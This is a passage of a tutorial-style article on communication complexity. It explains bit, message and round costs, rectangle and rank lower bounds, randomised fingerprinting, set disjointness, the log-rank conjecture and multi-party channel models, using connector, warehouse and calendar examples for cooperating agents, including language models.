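# Minimal communication for shared tasks: communication complexity and the cost of coordinating agents

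## What is counted when agents communicate

Communication complexity is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how little parties can communicate and still complete a task when none of them has all the information it requires. Computer scientists developed it for processors that share a calculation, and have since applied it to chip design, data structures and the analysis of large data streams. Teams of language models face the same problem because each model has only part of the material and every message uses resources.

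A customer has ordered a connector and a parcel has arrived. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and they need to find out whether the two match. If the catalogue has eight types, three bits (binary digits, each a 0 or a 1) are enough to name one, so it takes six bits for both agents to announce their types. They need only four if the first agent sends its type in three bits and the second replies with one bit for yes or no. No exchange with fewer bits is certain to give the right answer. Rao and Yehudayoff's textbook *Communication Complexity* gives the general rule that *n* + 1 bits are enough to decide whether two strings of *n* bits are equal, and that no protocol that avoids random choices can use fewer.

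### The basic model

An agent is anything that holds information, computes with it and sends messages, such as a person, a processor or a language model. Its private input is the information that only it has at the start. Before the inputs arrive, the agents agree on a protocol, a rule that determines who sends what and when, based on each agent's input and the messages it has seen. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, adds that the protocol must also specify when the exchange ends and what the answer is.

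The transcript is the sequence of bits that the agents send. Roughgarden's example is the matching problem with only four types, each encoded in two bits. The first agent sends its first bit. If the second agent's first bit differs, it reports a mismatch and both stop. Otherwise it confirms, the first agent sends its second bit, and the second agent announces the result. There are sixteen possible pairs of inputs but only ten possible transcripts, because an early stop looks the same for several pairs. After an early stop, the first agent knows that the types differ but not which type arrived. Agents can need fewer bits because they can often reach an answer without learning each other's inputs.

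Let *f* be the function that gives the right answer for each pair of inputs *x* and *y*. Its communication complexity, in a formula that Yüksel (2013), in *Information and Communication Complexity of Networked Control Systems*, writes with slightly different symbols, is

$$D(f) = \min_{\Pi}\ \max_{(x,y)}\ |\Pi(x,y)|$$

where Π ranges over the protocols that give the right answer on every pair of inputs, and |Π(x, y)| is the number of bits in the transcript. One reads it from the inside out: take a protocol, find the input on which it costs most, then choose the protocol whose highest cost is lowest.

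Agents have to commit to a protocol before they know the inputs, so the definition takes the maximum number of bits over all inputs for each protocol, and then the minimum over protocols. If the protocol could be chosen after seeing the inputs, two bits would be enough for any pair of connectors, however long the catalogue. For example, if the first agent held a USB-C connector, the chosen protocol could have it send one bit meaning "mine is a USB-C" and the second agent reply yes or no. The protocol would still be correct on other pairs because the agents would fall back on the ordinary method if the first bit was a no.

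Andrew Yao founded the subject with *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). He imagined two people who each know one whole number and take turns sending single bits until they can determine *f*, a function of both numbers. In his example, *f* is whether the sum is odd, and one bit is enough because the first person only has to tell the second whether the first number is odd. Harold Abelson had studied a version with real-valued messages a year earlier, according to *Patterned non-determinism in communication complexity* (2023), and Yao moved the question to discrete bits.

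Definitions of communication complexity vary in ways that change exact bit counts but matter little when the counts are large. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, put the complexity of parity at two bits because they require the last message to be the answer, whereas Yao let the receiver of the last bit work out the answer privately. Most modern authors also let one agent send several bits in a row, while Yao required strict alternation. Hirahara, Ilango and Loff (2025), in *Communication Complexity is NP-hard*, note that the alternating and modern definitions never differ by more than a factor of two.

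### Bits, messages, rounds and tokens

The theory that began with Yao measures communication in bits. People who build networks often count messages instead, and *On the fundamental limitations of performance for distributed decision-making in robotic networks* (2014) spells out that each message then counts the same whatever its type and size. *A Near-Optimal Deterministic Distributed Synchronizer* (2023) warns that some writers use "communication complexity" for the number of messages. Others count rounds, where a round is one step in which agents send messages and then read what arrived. Rounds measure waiting, and *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a set of lecture notes, states the underlying assumption that message delays dominate and local computation takes no time.

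These units can rank the same two protocols in opposite orders. Suppose a warehouse agent holds a table with one bit for each of 1,024 parts, in stock or not, and a sales agent wants to know about one part. The warehouse agent could send the whole table unasked, which takes one message and 1,024 bits. Or the sales agent could send the ten-bit part number and get one bit back, which takes two messages and 11 bits.

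| Protocol | Bits | Messages | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the whole table | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask about one part, then answer | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Asking takes about one-ninetieth as many bits as sending the table, but twice as many messages and rounds. If the line is fast but the warehouse agent reads its messages once a day, sending the table is the sensible choice.

The order in which agents send messages can decide whether a task succeeds, even when the number of bits is the same. In an example of Yüksel's, one agent knows which of two binary values matters, a second agent knows both values, and both must act on the one that matters. Two bits are enough if they take turns, since the first agent can say which value matters and the second can then send it. If both must send at the same time, two bits cannot guarantee success. The second agent does not yet know which value to send, and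 if it uses both bits to send both values, it never learns which one to act on.

Waiting can also replace messages. Suppose agents with synchronized clocks must choose a leader. Each waits as many rounds as its own identity number, and the first to announce itself becomes the leader. One announcement is enough, but the wait may last billions of rounds if the identity numbers are that large. The lecture notes mention leader-election methods of this kind, which use very few messages and have no time limit, and call them a gross abuse of the assumption that agents are synchronized. The agents get information from silence, which a count of bits alone does not capture. In the two-agent model, Arora and Barak count silence as one additional bit of communication.

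Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are typically a short word or a piece of a longer one, and their users usually pay by the token. The number of bits a token carries varies. *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives the maximum as the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 15 to 17 bits. A token carries that much only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, so *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rejects token count as a measure of length and uses the probability that a model gives each token. A token that the reader expected with probability one half carries one bit. The sentence "The customer ordered the USB-C connector" is roughly ten tokens long and could carry up to 170 bits, but it conveys three. Message length also does not measure the computation involved. The receiving model must process what it gets, and *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found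 that delivering fewer tokens can require the models to do more computation.

### Bounds, growth and chance

An upper bound is a cost that some known protocol achieves, and a lower bound is a cost that no protocol can beat. For the eight connectors, both bounds are four bits, so that is the minimum cost. One working protocol is enough to prove an upper bound, but a lower bound has to hold for every possible protocol. Theorists usually prove lower bounds by counting how many different transcripts a correct protocol must be able to produce.

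For large inputs, how fast the number of bits grows matters more than the exact number, and three symbols describe this growth. The number of bits is O(*n*) if, from some input size onward, it stays below a constant multiple of *n*, Ω(*n*) if it stays above some positive constant multiple of *n*, and Θ(*n*) if both hold. In the warehouse problem, which theorists call INDEX, asking and answering takes O(log *t*) bits for a table of *t* entries. If the warehouse agent must send a single message without first receiving a question, it needs Ω(*t*) bits, even if the agents share random bits. *Unit Interval Selection in Random Order Streams* (2026) uses this standard result. The notation hides constant factors, so a protocol that uses *n* bits and one that uses fifty times as many are both Θ(*n*). That difference is harmless in a proof, but it matters when someone has to pay for the communication.

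Rao and Yehudayoff describe one of the earliest applications of communication lower bounds, the design of chips. An engineer can always cut a chip of area *A* into two parts, each with a similar share of the inputs, by severing only about √*A* wires. The two parts are like two agents who communicate through those wires. So if a function needs a conversation of *t* bits, any chip that computes it needs an area of about *t*².

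Yao asked in 1979 how hard it is to compute D(*f*) from the full table of answers. Hirahara and colleagues proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard under the modern definition, so a fast method would yield fast methods for many other problems, such as the satisfiability of logical formulas, for which none is known. Gaspers, He and Mackenzie (2025), in *NP-Hardness and Additive Inapproximability of Deterministic Communication Complexity*, independently proved the same result. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard under Yao's original rules, and that even estimating D(*f*) to within any fixed number of bits is NP-hard. Neither paper settles whether a fast estimate could come within a factor of two. In practice, then, people find the cost of a task by proving upper and lower bounds on it.

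The maximum in the formula makes communication complexity a worst-case measure, and the protocol with the best worst case may not have the best average. Roughgarden's bit-by-bit comparison, extended to the eight connector types, takes six bits when the types match, while sending the type and getting a reply always takes four. If both types are random, though, most comparisons stop early and the bit-by-bit protocol averages only 3.5 bits. If instead nine deliveries in ten are correct and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven types, its average rises to about 5.7 bits, which is worse than four. An average therefore depends on knowing how likely each input is. A worst-case measure doesn't, but it is pessimistic about tasks whose hard inputs are rare.

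All the protocols so far are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same transcript. A randomised protocol uses random choices and may err with a small, stated probability. This helps little with eight connectors but much more with long records, because the agents can compare short random fingerprints of them. Rao and Yehudayoff show that *k* + 1 bits are enough for an error probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, whatever the length. Checking whether two files of a million bits each are identical takes 1,000,001 bits with a deterministic protocol, but only 21 with a randomised one that errs less than once in a million times. That figure assumes both agents see the same random bits without having to communicate them. If each must draw its own, the number of bits needed to check equality grows as Θ(log *n*), which is still small, as Pitassi (2022) explains in *Communication Complexity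 and Applications*.

The bound on error probability holds for every pair of inputs, typical or not. Averaging over a protocol's random choices also matters far less than averaging over inputs. Roughgarden argues that if a protocol uses *k* bits on average over its random choices, it exceeds 10*k* at most a tenth of the time. The agents can therefore stop at 10*k*, accept a little more error, and then reduce the error by repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote. This changes the number of bits only by a constant factor.

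### What the basic model leaves out

This model does not count computation, which can have strange consequences. Arora and Barak give a task in which one agent holds a string of bits and the other holds a computer program. The answer is yes if the string consists entirely of ones and the program eventually halts when run on it. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, but two bits of communication are enough here because the model gives the agents unlimited computing power.

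Limits on agents' computing power can greatly increase the number of bits they must send. *Communication vs. Computation* (Harsha, Ishai and colleagues, 2007) constructs a task in which one agent holds a puzzle and a string of bits while the other holds a proposed solution. If the solution is right, the answer depends on both the string and the solution. Anyone who has both agents' inputs can compute the answer quickly. An agent with unlimited computing power can solve the puzzle itself, use a short randomised check to confirm that the other agent has the same solution, and announce the answer, all in O(log *n*) bits. If the puzzle is as hard as cryptographers routinely assume, agents with ordinary computing power must send vastly more. Low communication complexity therefore guarantees only that few bits are needed, not that the computation is feasible, which is a serious limitation for language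 models because computation is their main expense.

The channel in Yao's model is also perfect, so every bit arrives and the difficulty lies in choosing which bits to send. Arora and Barak contrast this with information theory, where the problem is to get a message through noise. Yao's model also assumes that no agent fails or misbehaves. When some agents may, what is counted can change. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) counts only the messages that correct processes send, which makes sense because a corrupted process could send any number.

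Roughgarden also assumes that the agents share one goal and cooperate fully, so the model excludes a supplier who would rather not admit to a wrong delivery. The count leaves out any communication needed to establish a shared language. The bits 101 mean "USB-C" only because both agents have the same numbered catalogue, which they agreed on before the count began.

Other fields arrived at related questions independently. Researchers in distributed computing studied how processors can agree on a value or elect a leader over networks that delay or lose messages, and they counted messages and rounds. In economics, Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, asked how large a set of possible messages a market or planning procedure needs to reach an efficient allocation. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied what members of a team with a common aim should tell one another when communication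 is costly. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* connects Yao's problem to this wider family. Each agent makes its own observation and then chooses an action, and the actions must be compatible with each other and with what the agents observed. Computing a function is the special case in which the only acceptable outcome is that both agents output the right answer.

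## Two agents computing an answer from separate inputs

With eight connector types, a four-bit protocol can decide whether a delivery matches an order, but no three-bit protocol can. When inputs are long, there are too many protocols to prove such a lower bound by checking each one. Lower-bound proofs instead start from a property that all protocols share, which is easiest to see in a table of answers.

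### Rectangles in the table of answers

Textbooks call the two agents Alice and Bob. A table can represent their problem, with a row for each of Alice's possible inputs, a column for each of Bob's, and the right answer in each cell. The table below is for a catalogue of four types. Its letters stand for the ten transcripts of the bit-by-bit comparison, in which Alice sends her first bit and continues only if Bob's first bit matches.

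| Alice \ Bob | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | A: yes | B: no | C: no | C: no |
| **01** | D: no | E: yes | C: no | C: no |
| **10** | F: no | F: no | G: yes | H: no |
| **11** | F: no | F: no | I: no | J: yes |

Transcript C arises when Alice's first bit is 0 and Bob's is 1, and it covers the cells where two rows cross two columns. Every transcript of every protocol likewise covers the cells where a set of rows crosses a set of columns. This set of cells is called a rectangle, even when the rows or columns are not adjacent. All cells are possible before anyone sends a bit. Each bit from Alice depends only on her input and the earlier bits, so it rules out some rows but no columns. Each bit from Bob rules out columns in the same way.

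So if the input pairs (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) produce the same transcript, the crossed pairs (*x*, *y*′) and (*x*′, *y*) do too. The transcript also determines the answer, so a correct protocol must divide the table into rectangles that each contain only one answer. A protocol that uses at most *c* bits has at most 2ᶜ transcripts, so if a table needs more than 2ᶜ such rectangles, *c* bits are not enough.

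For equality, the "yes" cells lie on the diagonal. If two of them, (*x*, *x*) and (*x*′, *x*′), shared a transcript, then (*x*, *x*′) would have that transcript too, and the agents would declare two different strings equal. So each of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits needs its own transcript, and the "no" cells need at least one more. Since there are more than 2ⁿ transcripts, the agents need *n* + 1 bits. Under Yao's original convention, the same argument gives *n* bits.

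The diagonal is a fooling set. Gladkov and Mitrofanov (2026), in *The Odd Shift is not sofic in dimensions $d \ge 3$*, define a fooling set as a set of input pairs that have the same answer, where swapping the second inputs of any two pairs produces at least one pair with the other answer. No two members can share a rectangle, so computing the answer requires at least log₂ *s* bits when the fooling set has *s* members.

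A helper who can see both strings can convince Alice and Bob that their strings differ by naming a position and the bit that Alice has there. Each agent can check this hint against their own string. Gladkov and Mitrofanov describe this as covering the "no" cells with 2*n* rectangles, which may overlap. For strings of a million bits, the hint is 21 bits long. But to convince the agents that their strings match, the helper needs a million bits, because it is still the case that no two cells on the diagonal can share a rectangle.

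### The rank of the table

Fooling sets are sometimes far too small to prove a useful lower bound. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a list of items from a catalogue of 1,000, and they want to know whether the number of items on both lists is odd. No fooling set for this task has more than about a million members, so the method can prove a lower bound of at most about 20 bits, although the task requires about 1,000.

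Linear algebra finds the rest. Write the table with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Its rank is the largest number of rows such that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. A table that has ones in a single rectangle and zeros elsewhere has rank one, since all its nonzero rows are identical. Dahiya, in *Progress on the Log-Rank Conjecture*, sets out the argument that follows. A protocol with *c* bits cuts the table into at most 2ᶜ rectangles, so the table is a sum of at most 2ᶜ tables of rank one, and its own rank cannot exceed 2ᶜ. Hence

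$$D(f) \ge \log_2 \operatorname{rank}(f)$$

Kurt Mehlhorn and Erik Schmidt proved this bound in 1982. For the odd-overlap task, the rank is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, which gives 1,000 bits. For equality, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so no row is a combination of the others and the rank is 2ⁿ.

*Lossless Hardness Condensation in Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2026) treats the last bit as announcing the answer, which raises the lower bound by one bit. A *c*-bit protocol has at most 2ᶜ⁻¹ possible transcripts before that bit. The agent who sends it uses only their own input and the transcript so far, so the "yes" cells for each of those transcripts form a single rectangle. The rank is therefore at most 2ᶜ⁻¹, and equality needs *n* + 1 bits by this argument too.

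Rank also gives an upper bound, though it is exponentially larger than the lower bound. A table of zeros and ones with rank *r* has at most 2ʳ different rows, because the entries in *r* well-chosen columns determine the rest of each row. Alice can therefore tell Bob which of these rows she has in *r* bits, and Bob can reply with the one-bit answer. So they need between log₂ *r* and *r* + 1 bits.

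### Random fingerprints

The proof for equality holds only if every answer must be right. If Alice and Bob accept a small chance of error, they can check whether two files of a million bits match by exchanging 63 bits. Each treats its file as a whole number. Alice picks a prime at random from the first 100 million primes, divides her number by it, and sends the prime and the remainder. Bob divides his number by the same prime and replies with one bit for whether the remainders agree. The 100-millionth prime is less than 2³¹, so the prime and the remainder take at most 31 bits each, and Alice sends 62 bits.

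If the files are the same, the remainders always agree. If they differ, the remainders agree only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. For example, 1,000 and 1,021 differ by 21, which is 3 × 7, so only the primes 3 and 7 would mislead Bob. Two million-bit numbers differ by less than 2 to the power of a million, and every prime factor is at least 2, so the difference has fewer than a million prime factors. The chance that Alice picked one of them from the 100 million primes is therefore less than 1%.

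That estimate is too high, because different primes can't all be as small as 2. A number of this size can have at most about 56,000 different prime factors, which brings the chance of error below 0.06%.

The guarantee holds for any two files, even if an adversary wrote them, as long as Alice draws the prime after the files are fixed. Anyone who knew the prime in advance could easily write a different file with the same remainder.

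Alice has to send the prime because Bob can't see her random choices. If they share a source of random bits, she doesn't need to send it. Both look at the same random selection of positions, and Alice tells Bob whether her file has an odd number of ones there. If the files differ, this parity differs with probability one half, so 20 such bits leave less than one chance in a million of missing a difference. This protocol gives the 21-bit figure for million-bit files. For any problem on *n*-bit inputs, shared random bits save at most O(log *n*) bits of communication if slightly more error is allowed, because Alice and Bob could instead agree beforehand on a modest list of random strings and have Alice name one.

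Random primes also help with harder questions. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold part of the entries of an *n*-by-*n* matrix of whole numbers, each *k* bits long, and want to know whether its determinant is zero. According to *Communication Complexity of Integer Matrix Singularity* (2026), deterministic protocols need a number of bits proportional to *n*²*k*, while a random prime reduces this to O(*n*² log(*nk*)). As with files, the agents can work with remainders and rarely go wrong, because a nonzero determinant has a limited number of prime factors.

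### Finding a shared item

In the set disjointness problem, Alice and Bob each have a list drawn from the same catalogue of *n* items and want to know whether any item is on both. A deterministic protocol needs *n* + 1 bits, the same as for equality. To see why, we can pair each possible list with the list of all the items it leaves out. The two lists in each pair share no items, but if we swap the second lists of any two pairs, at least one of the new pairs shares an item. These 2ⁿ pairs therefore form a fooling set.

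Randomised protocols can solve equality with very few bits, but disjointness still needs a number of bits proportional to *n*. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved this first, and Alexander Razborov gave a simpler proof in 1992. He used a mixture of inputs in which each list contains about a quarter of the catalogue. Three times out of four the lists have nothing in common, and otherwise they share exactly one item. Razborov showed that every deterministic protocol that sends too few bits often errs on this mixture. The result extends to randomised protocols because each one is a random choice among deterministic protocols. If a randomised protocol has a small chance of error on every input, at least one of those deterministic protocols rarely errs on the mixture, so that protocol must send many bits.

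A later proof explains more clearly where the cost comes from. Its authors, Ziv Bar-Yossef, T. S. Jayram, Ravi Kumar and D. Sivakumar, counted information instead of bits. In the form that is now standard, the information cost of a protocol is the amount that the transcript Π teaches each agent about the other's input, on average over some chosen distribution of inputs:

$$IC(\Pi) = I(X;\Pi \mid Y) + I(Y;\Pi \mid X)$$

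Here *X* and *Y* are Alice's and Bob's inputs, and *I*(*X*; Π | *Y*) is how much, in bits, reading the transcript Π reduces uncertainty about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. A transcript of *c* bits can't convey more than *c* bits of information in total.

The proof uses inputs in which the agents share no item. For each item, an independent coin flip decides which agent lacks it, and the other agent has it with probability one half. Because the items are independent, the information the transcript reveals about each of them adds up to at most *c* bits, so for at least one item it reveals at most *c*/*n* bits.

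Two agents who hold one bit each can use this protocol to check whether both bits are 1. They put their bits in the place of that item and fill in the rest of their lists at random by the same rule. Because that rule never produces a shared item, the lists overlap exactly when both bits are 1. So a protocol that solves disjointness with *c* bits yields one that solves the one-bit problem while revealing at most *c*/*n* bits of information.

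It remains to show that the tiny problem can't be solved for almost nothing, and here the rectangles return. In a randomised protocol, the probability of a transcript *t* is a factor that depends on Alice's input times a factor that depends on Bob's. Writing *P*₀₁(*t*) for the probability when Alice holds 0 and Bob holds 1, and so on, we get

$$P_{00}(t)\,P_{11}(t) = P_{01}(t)\,P_{10}(t)$$

Under the rule above, only the inputs 00, 01 and 10 occur, so a transcript that revealed almost nothing would look nearly the same for all three. By the equation, it would then look nearly the same for 11 too. But 11 is the only input with a different answer, so the agents would often be wrong. The transcript for the tiny problem must therefore reveal at least some fixed amount of information, and *c* must be at least that amount times *n*.

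In 2013 Mark Braverman and colleagues showed that disjointness takes about 0.48 bits per catalogue item when the protocol's chance of error is close to zero, so randomness saves roughly half the bits. Braverman and Anup Rao had already shown that information cost is the number of bits per task that agents need to exchange when they solve many independent copies of a task together, which gives the measure a meaning outside these proofs.

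Finding a time to meet is the same problem, with free slots as the items. Suppose a working year has 4,000 half-hour slots. A protocol that never errs needs 4,001 bits to establish whether a common free slot exists, and the randomised one needs around 1,900. People rarely notice this when they arrange a meeting because most calendars are easy. If both agents are free half the time at random, Alice can propose one of her free slots in 12 bits and Bob can answer in one. They will need two proposals on average, or 26 bits. Nearly full calendars are also easy, since an agent with ten free slots can list them in 120 bits. The hard case is two agents who each have many free slots but almost none in common.

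### Approximate comparison

Approximate answers often take less communication than exact ones, but comparing strings is an exception. The gap-Hamming task gives Alice and Bob strings of *n* bits and asks whether the strings differ in more than *n*/2 + √*n* positions or in fewer than *n*/2 − √*n*, with any answer acceptable in between. Piotr Indyk and David Woodruff proved in the early 2000s that a single one-way message needs a number of bits proportional to *n*. Amit Chakrabarti and Oded Regev showed in 2011 that the agents need that many bits even if they can exchange any number of messages and accept some error. The bound holds for strings chosen at random, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual inputs.

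The obvious method is for Alice and Bob to compare a random sample of positions. With 10,000 positions, they can estimate the share in which two files differ to within about one percentage point, whatever the length of the files. Getting within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many positions, or a million. For files of a million bits, that is the whole file. Gap-Hamming requires this precision at that length, because √*n* is 1,000, a tenth of a percent of *n*. The bound shows that no method beats sampling by more than a constant factor.

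Alice and Bob can check whether their million-bit files are identical by exchanging 63 bits, but they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to the files' length to tell whether the files differ in slightly more or slightly less than half their positions.

### Asking first

In disjointness and gap-Hamming, the agents must exchange at least a constant fraction of the input length in bits, however many rounds they use. Conversation does help in INDEX, the warehouse problem. If Alice holds a table of 1,024 bits and Bob wants one of them, he can send her its 10-bit position and she can reply with the bit, for a total of 11 bits.

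Suppose instead that Alice must send a single message without hearing from Bob. If Bob's answer must always be correct, she must send a different message for each table. If two tables led to the same message, Bob would give the same answer for both, and it would be wrong for one of them whenever he wanted an entry where they differ. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, so she needs 1,024 bits.

Allowing errors helps only a little. Let ε be the largest acceptable chance of error on any entry, and let the table be random. Bob can use Alice's message to guess any entry he likes, and a guess that is wrong with probability ε still removes at least 1 − H(ε) bits of uncertainty about that entry, where

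$$H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

The entries are independent, so these amounts add up over the table, as they did over the catalogue in the disjointness proof. Alice's message must therefore have at least (1 − H(ε)) × 1,024 bits, which is about 941 bits for an error of 1%, 544 for 10%, and 84 for one third. Each bound is proportional to the size of the table, and even the smallest is nearly eight times the number of bits needed when Bob asks for the entry he wants.

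A one-way message needs at most exponentially more bits than a conversation. For any deterministic protocol, Alice can send a list of the bits she would send at every point where it might be her turn, and Bob can use the list to follow the protocol on his own. A protocol of *c* bits has fewer than 2ᶜ such points, so her message is shorter than 2ᶜ bits. In INDEX, she has one such point for each of Bob's 1,024 possible questions, so she sends the whole table.

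Each further round can matter just as much. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a table of *n* entries, and each entry gives the position of an entry in the other's table. They start at a fixed entry in Alice's table and must follow these positions for *k* steps. If Alice goes first, they can take turns reporting the next position, using *k* messages of log₂ *n* bits each. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved in 1993 that with one round fewer, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to *n* for any fixed *k*. Researchers have also given lookup tasks of this kind to language models.

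### How far rank determines the cost

Rank is easy to compute from the table of answers, whereas computing communication complexity exactly is NP-hard, so it would be very useful if rank gave a good estimate of communication complexity. In 1988, László Lovász and Michael Saks conjectured that there is a fixed power *c* such that D(*f*) is at most a constant times (log₂ rank)ᶜ for every *f*. This is called the log-rank conjecture, and it is still open.

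The power can't be one. Suppose Alice and Bob each pair up *n* points on the left with *n* points on the right, and want to know whether their pairings together form one closed loop through all the points. Ran Raz and Boris Spieker showed that the logarithm of this task's rank is proportional to *n*, but the number of bits grows at least as fast as *n* log log *n*, even with a helper who sees both pairings. Gladkov and Mitrofanov used this result to settle a question about patterns on three-dimensional grids, where Alice sees the inside of a cube, Bob sees the outside, and the cube's surface is too small to carry enough information between them.

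Later constructions raised the power to two. Mika Göös, Toniann Pitassi and Thomas Watson found tasks whose cost is nearly the square of the log-rank. *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (Pabbaraju, 2026) removed the remaining logarithmic factors, so the cost matches the square up to a constant factor. No one has found a larger gap.

The best upper bound is far above this. Benny Sudakov and István Tomon proved in 2023 that the number of bits needed is at most a constant times the square root of the rank, a slight improvement on a bound by Shachar Lovett. Ignoring constants, the hardest known task with a table of rank 2¹⁰⁰ needs about 10,000 bits, while the best general upper bound is about 2⁵⁰ bits, or a million billion. *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (2026) also describes the gap as exponential.

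Progress in 2026 came mostly from special cases. In *Parity Decision Trees*, Zhang (2026) considers tasks in which the answer depends only on the positions where the two strings differ. Such an answer can be written as a polynomial modulo 2 in *n* bits, one for each position, that are 1 where the strings differ and 0 elsewhere. The polynomial's degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Zhang proved that for each fixed degree, the number of bits the agents must exchange grows only linearly with the log-rank. For degree three, it is at most 2 + 9 log₂ rank. The earlier bound raised the log-rank to a power that increased with the degree, so it confirmed the conjecture only for constant degree. Zhang's bound also confirms it when the degree grows no faster than the double logarithm of the rank. Equality is also a task of this type, but its degree is *n*, which is well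 outside that range.

*The Log-Rank Conjecture* (2025) describes a protocol as building the "yes" cells by adding rectangles that don't overlap. If subtracting rectangles is also allowed, the number needed is close to the rank, so the conjecture amounts to saying that subtraction never reduces the number needed by very much.

The corresponding conjecture for randomised protocols replaces the rank with the smallest rank of any table whose entries are all close to the correct ones. Arkadev Chattopadhyay, Nikhil Mande and Suhail Sherif disproved it in 2019 with a counterexample.

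Gladkov and Mitrofanov described the deterministic log-rank conjecture as open on 17 November 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many old problems. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, has forty entries in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard even to approximate. The term "log-rank" does not appear in any of their headings.

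## Many agents computing an answer together

Two agents with calendars of 4,000 half-hour slots need 4,001 bits to determine with certainty whether they share a free slot. If sixteen agents with such calendars want a slot when everyone is free, the number of bits also depends on what each agent knows at the start and who receives each message. Konrad, Robinson and Zamaraev (2020), in *Robust Lower Bounds for Graph Problems in the Blackboard Model of Communication*, classify multi-party models by these two properties.

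### What each agent knows and who receives a message

In the number-in-hand model, each agent sees only its own input. In the number-on-the-forehead model, which Ashok Chandra, Merrick Furst and Richard Lipton introduced in 1983, each agent sees every input except its own, like players around a table with cards stuck to their foreheads. The two models are essentially the same for two agents but can differ enormously for three. For example, to check with no risk of error that three files of a million bits each are identical, three agents must communicate at least a million bits if each sees only its own file, but only two bits if each sees the other two files. One agent reports whether the second and third files match, and another reports whether the first and third do.

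Comparing calendars also becomes easier. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*, point out that two agents can solve the problem by themselves, because one can write down the *n* bits that the other can't see. With more than log *n* agents, the number of bits needed grows only as a power of log *n*.

Theorists use the forehead model mainly to prove limits on circuits. The number-in-hand model describes most teams better, because each agent usually starts with files that no other agent has read. To set up a forehead team, someone would have to give every file to all but one of the agents, and the bit count doesn't include the reading this requires.

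Agents who see only their own inputs can communicate through three kinds of channel. With point-to-point links, each message reaches one recipient. With a coordinator, every agent talks only to one extra party that has no input of its own. On a blackboard, every agent can read every message, and each bit counts once however many agents read it.

A coordinator can relay any point-to-point message if the sender adds the recipient's number, which takes four bits for sixteen agents. So a task takes at most about log *k* times as many bits through a coordinator as over direct links, where *k* is the number of agents. The table gives the communication needed for the calendar task, which is set disjointness with *k* agents and *n* slots.

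| Channel | Growth in bits | A protocol for 16 agents and 4,000 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Point-to-point | Θ(*kn*), if *n* is at least proportional to *k* | 60,015 bits |
| Coordinator | Θ(*kn*), if *k* is at least proportional to log *n* | 64,016 bits |
| Blackboard | Θ(*n* log *k* + *k*) | about 23,000 bits |

The protocols for private channels are obvious. Over direct links, fifteen agents send their whole calendars to the sixteenth, which sends each of them the answer. With a coordinator, all sixteen agents send their whole calendars to the coordinator, which sends each of them the answer.

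### Why private messages cost *kn* bits

Over private channels, no protocol, even a randomised one, beats sending whole calendars by more than a constant factor. *A Tight Bound for Set Disjointness in the Message-Passing Model*, by Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, proved this for the coordinator in 2013. After allowing for the recipient labels, that result gave a lower bound of only *kn*/log *k* for direct links. *A New Approach to Multi-Party Peer-to-Peer Communication Complexity*, by Rosén and Urrutia, removed the gap with a proof that works on direct links without going through the coordinator.

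Both split the task into one small question per slot, as the two-agent proof does. Here the question is whether all *k* agents are free in that slot. The hard part is showing that a single slot requires about *k* bits, because it isn't obvious whose information to count.

Braverman and colleagues added what the coordinator learns to what the agents learn, and chose inputs that make at least one of the two amounts large. They needed both because either one can be small even when there is a lot of communication. For each slot, the coordinator could ask the agents in turn and stop at the first one who is busy. It would learn only that agent's number, which is log *k* bits. If the agents all send in their calendars instead, they learn nothing but the answer.

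On those inputs, a coin flip makes each slot easy or hard. In an easy slot, each agent is busy with probability one half. In a hard slot, exactly one agent, chosen at random, is busy. The coordinator can tell the two apart by asking a few agents, since several free agents in a row almost certainly mean a hard slot. But to rule out a hard slot as a time when everyone is free, it has to find the one busy agent.

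If the agents knew which slots were hard, each could keep its report short by listing only the hard slots when it was busy. But telling them takes about one bit per slot for each agent, or *kn* bits in all. If they don't know, they send about *k* bits per slot reporting busy times in easy slots, which the coordinator could have ruled out anyway. The proof shows that every protocol must use this much communication in at least one of these ways. The agents almost never have a common slot on these inputs, but the protocol can't just assume there is none, because it must also be right on the rare inputs where there is one.

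Direct links also let agents compute an answer together without learning anything else. To add up the agents' numbers, the first agent adds a secret random number to its own and passes the total on. Each agent adds its number and passes on the new total, until the first agent gets it back and subtracts the random number. If they do the arithmetic modulo some large number, every total the others see looks random. A measure of what each agent learns would then be close to zero, even though they have exchanged many bits.

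Rosén and Urrutia also count what each agent reveals:

$$MIC(\Pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big( I(X_{-i};\Pi_i \mid X_i R_i) + I(X_i;\Pi_i \mid X_{-i} R_{-i}) \Big)$$

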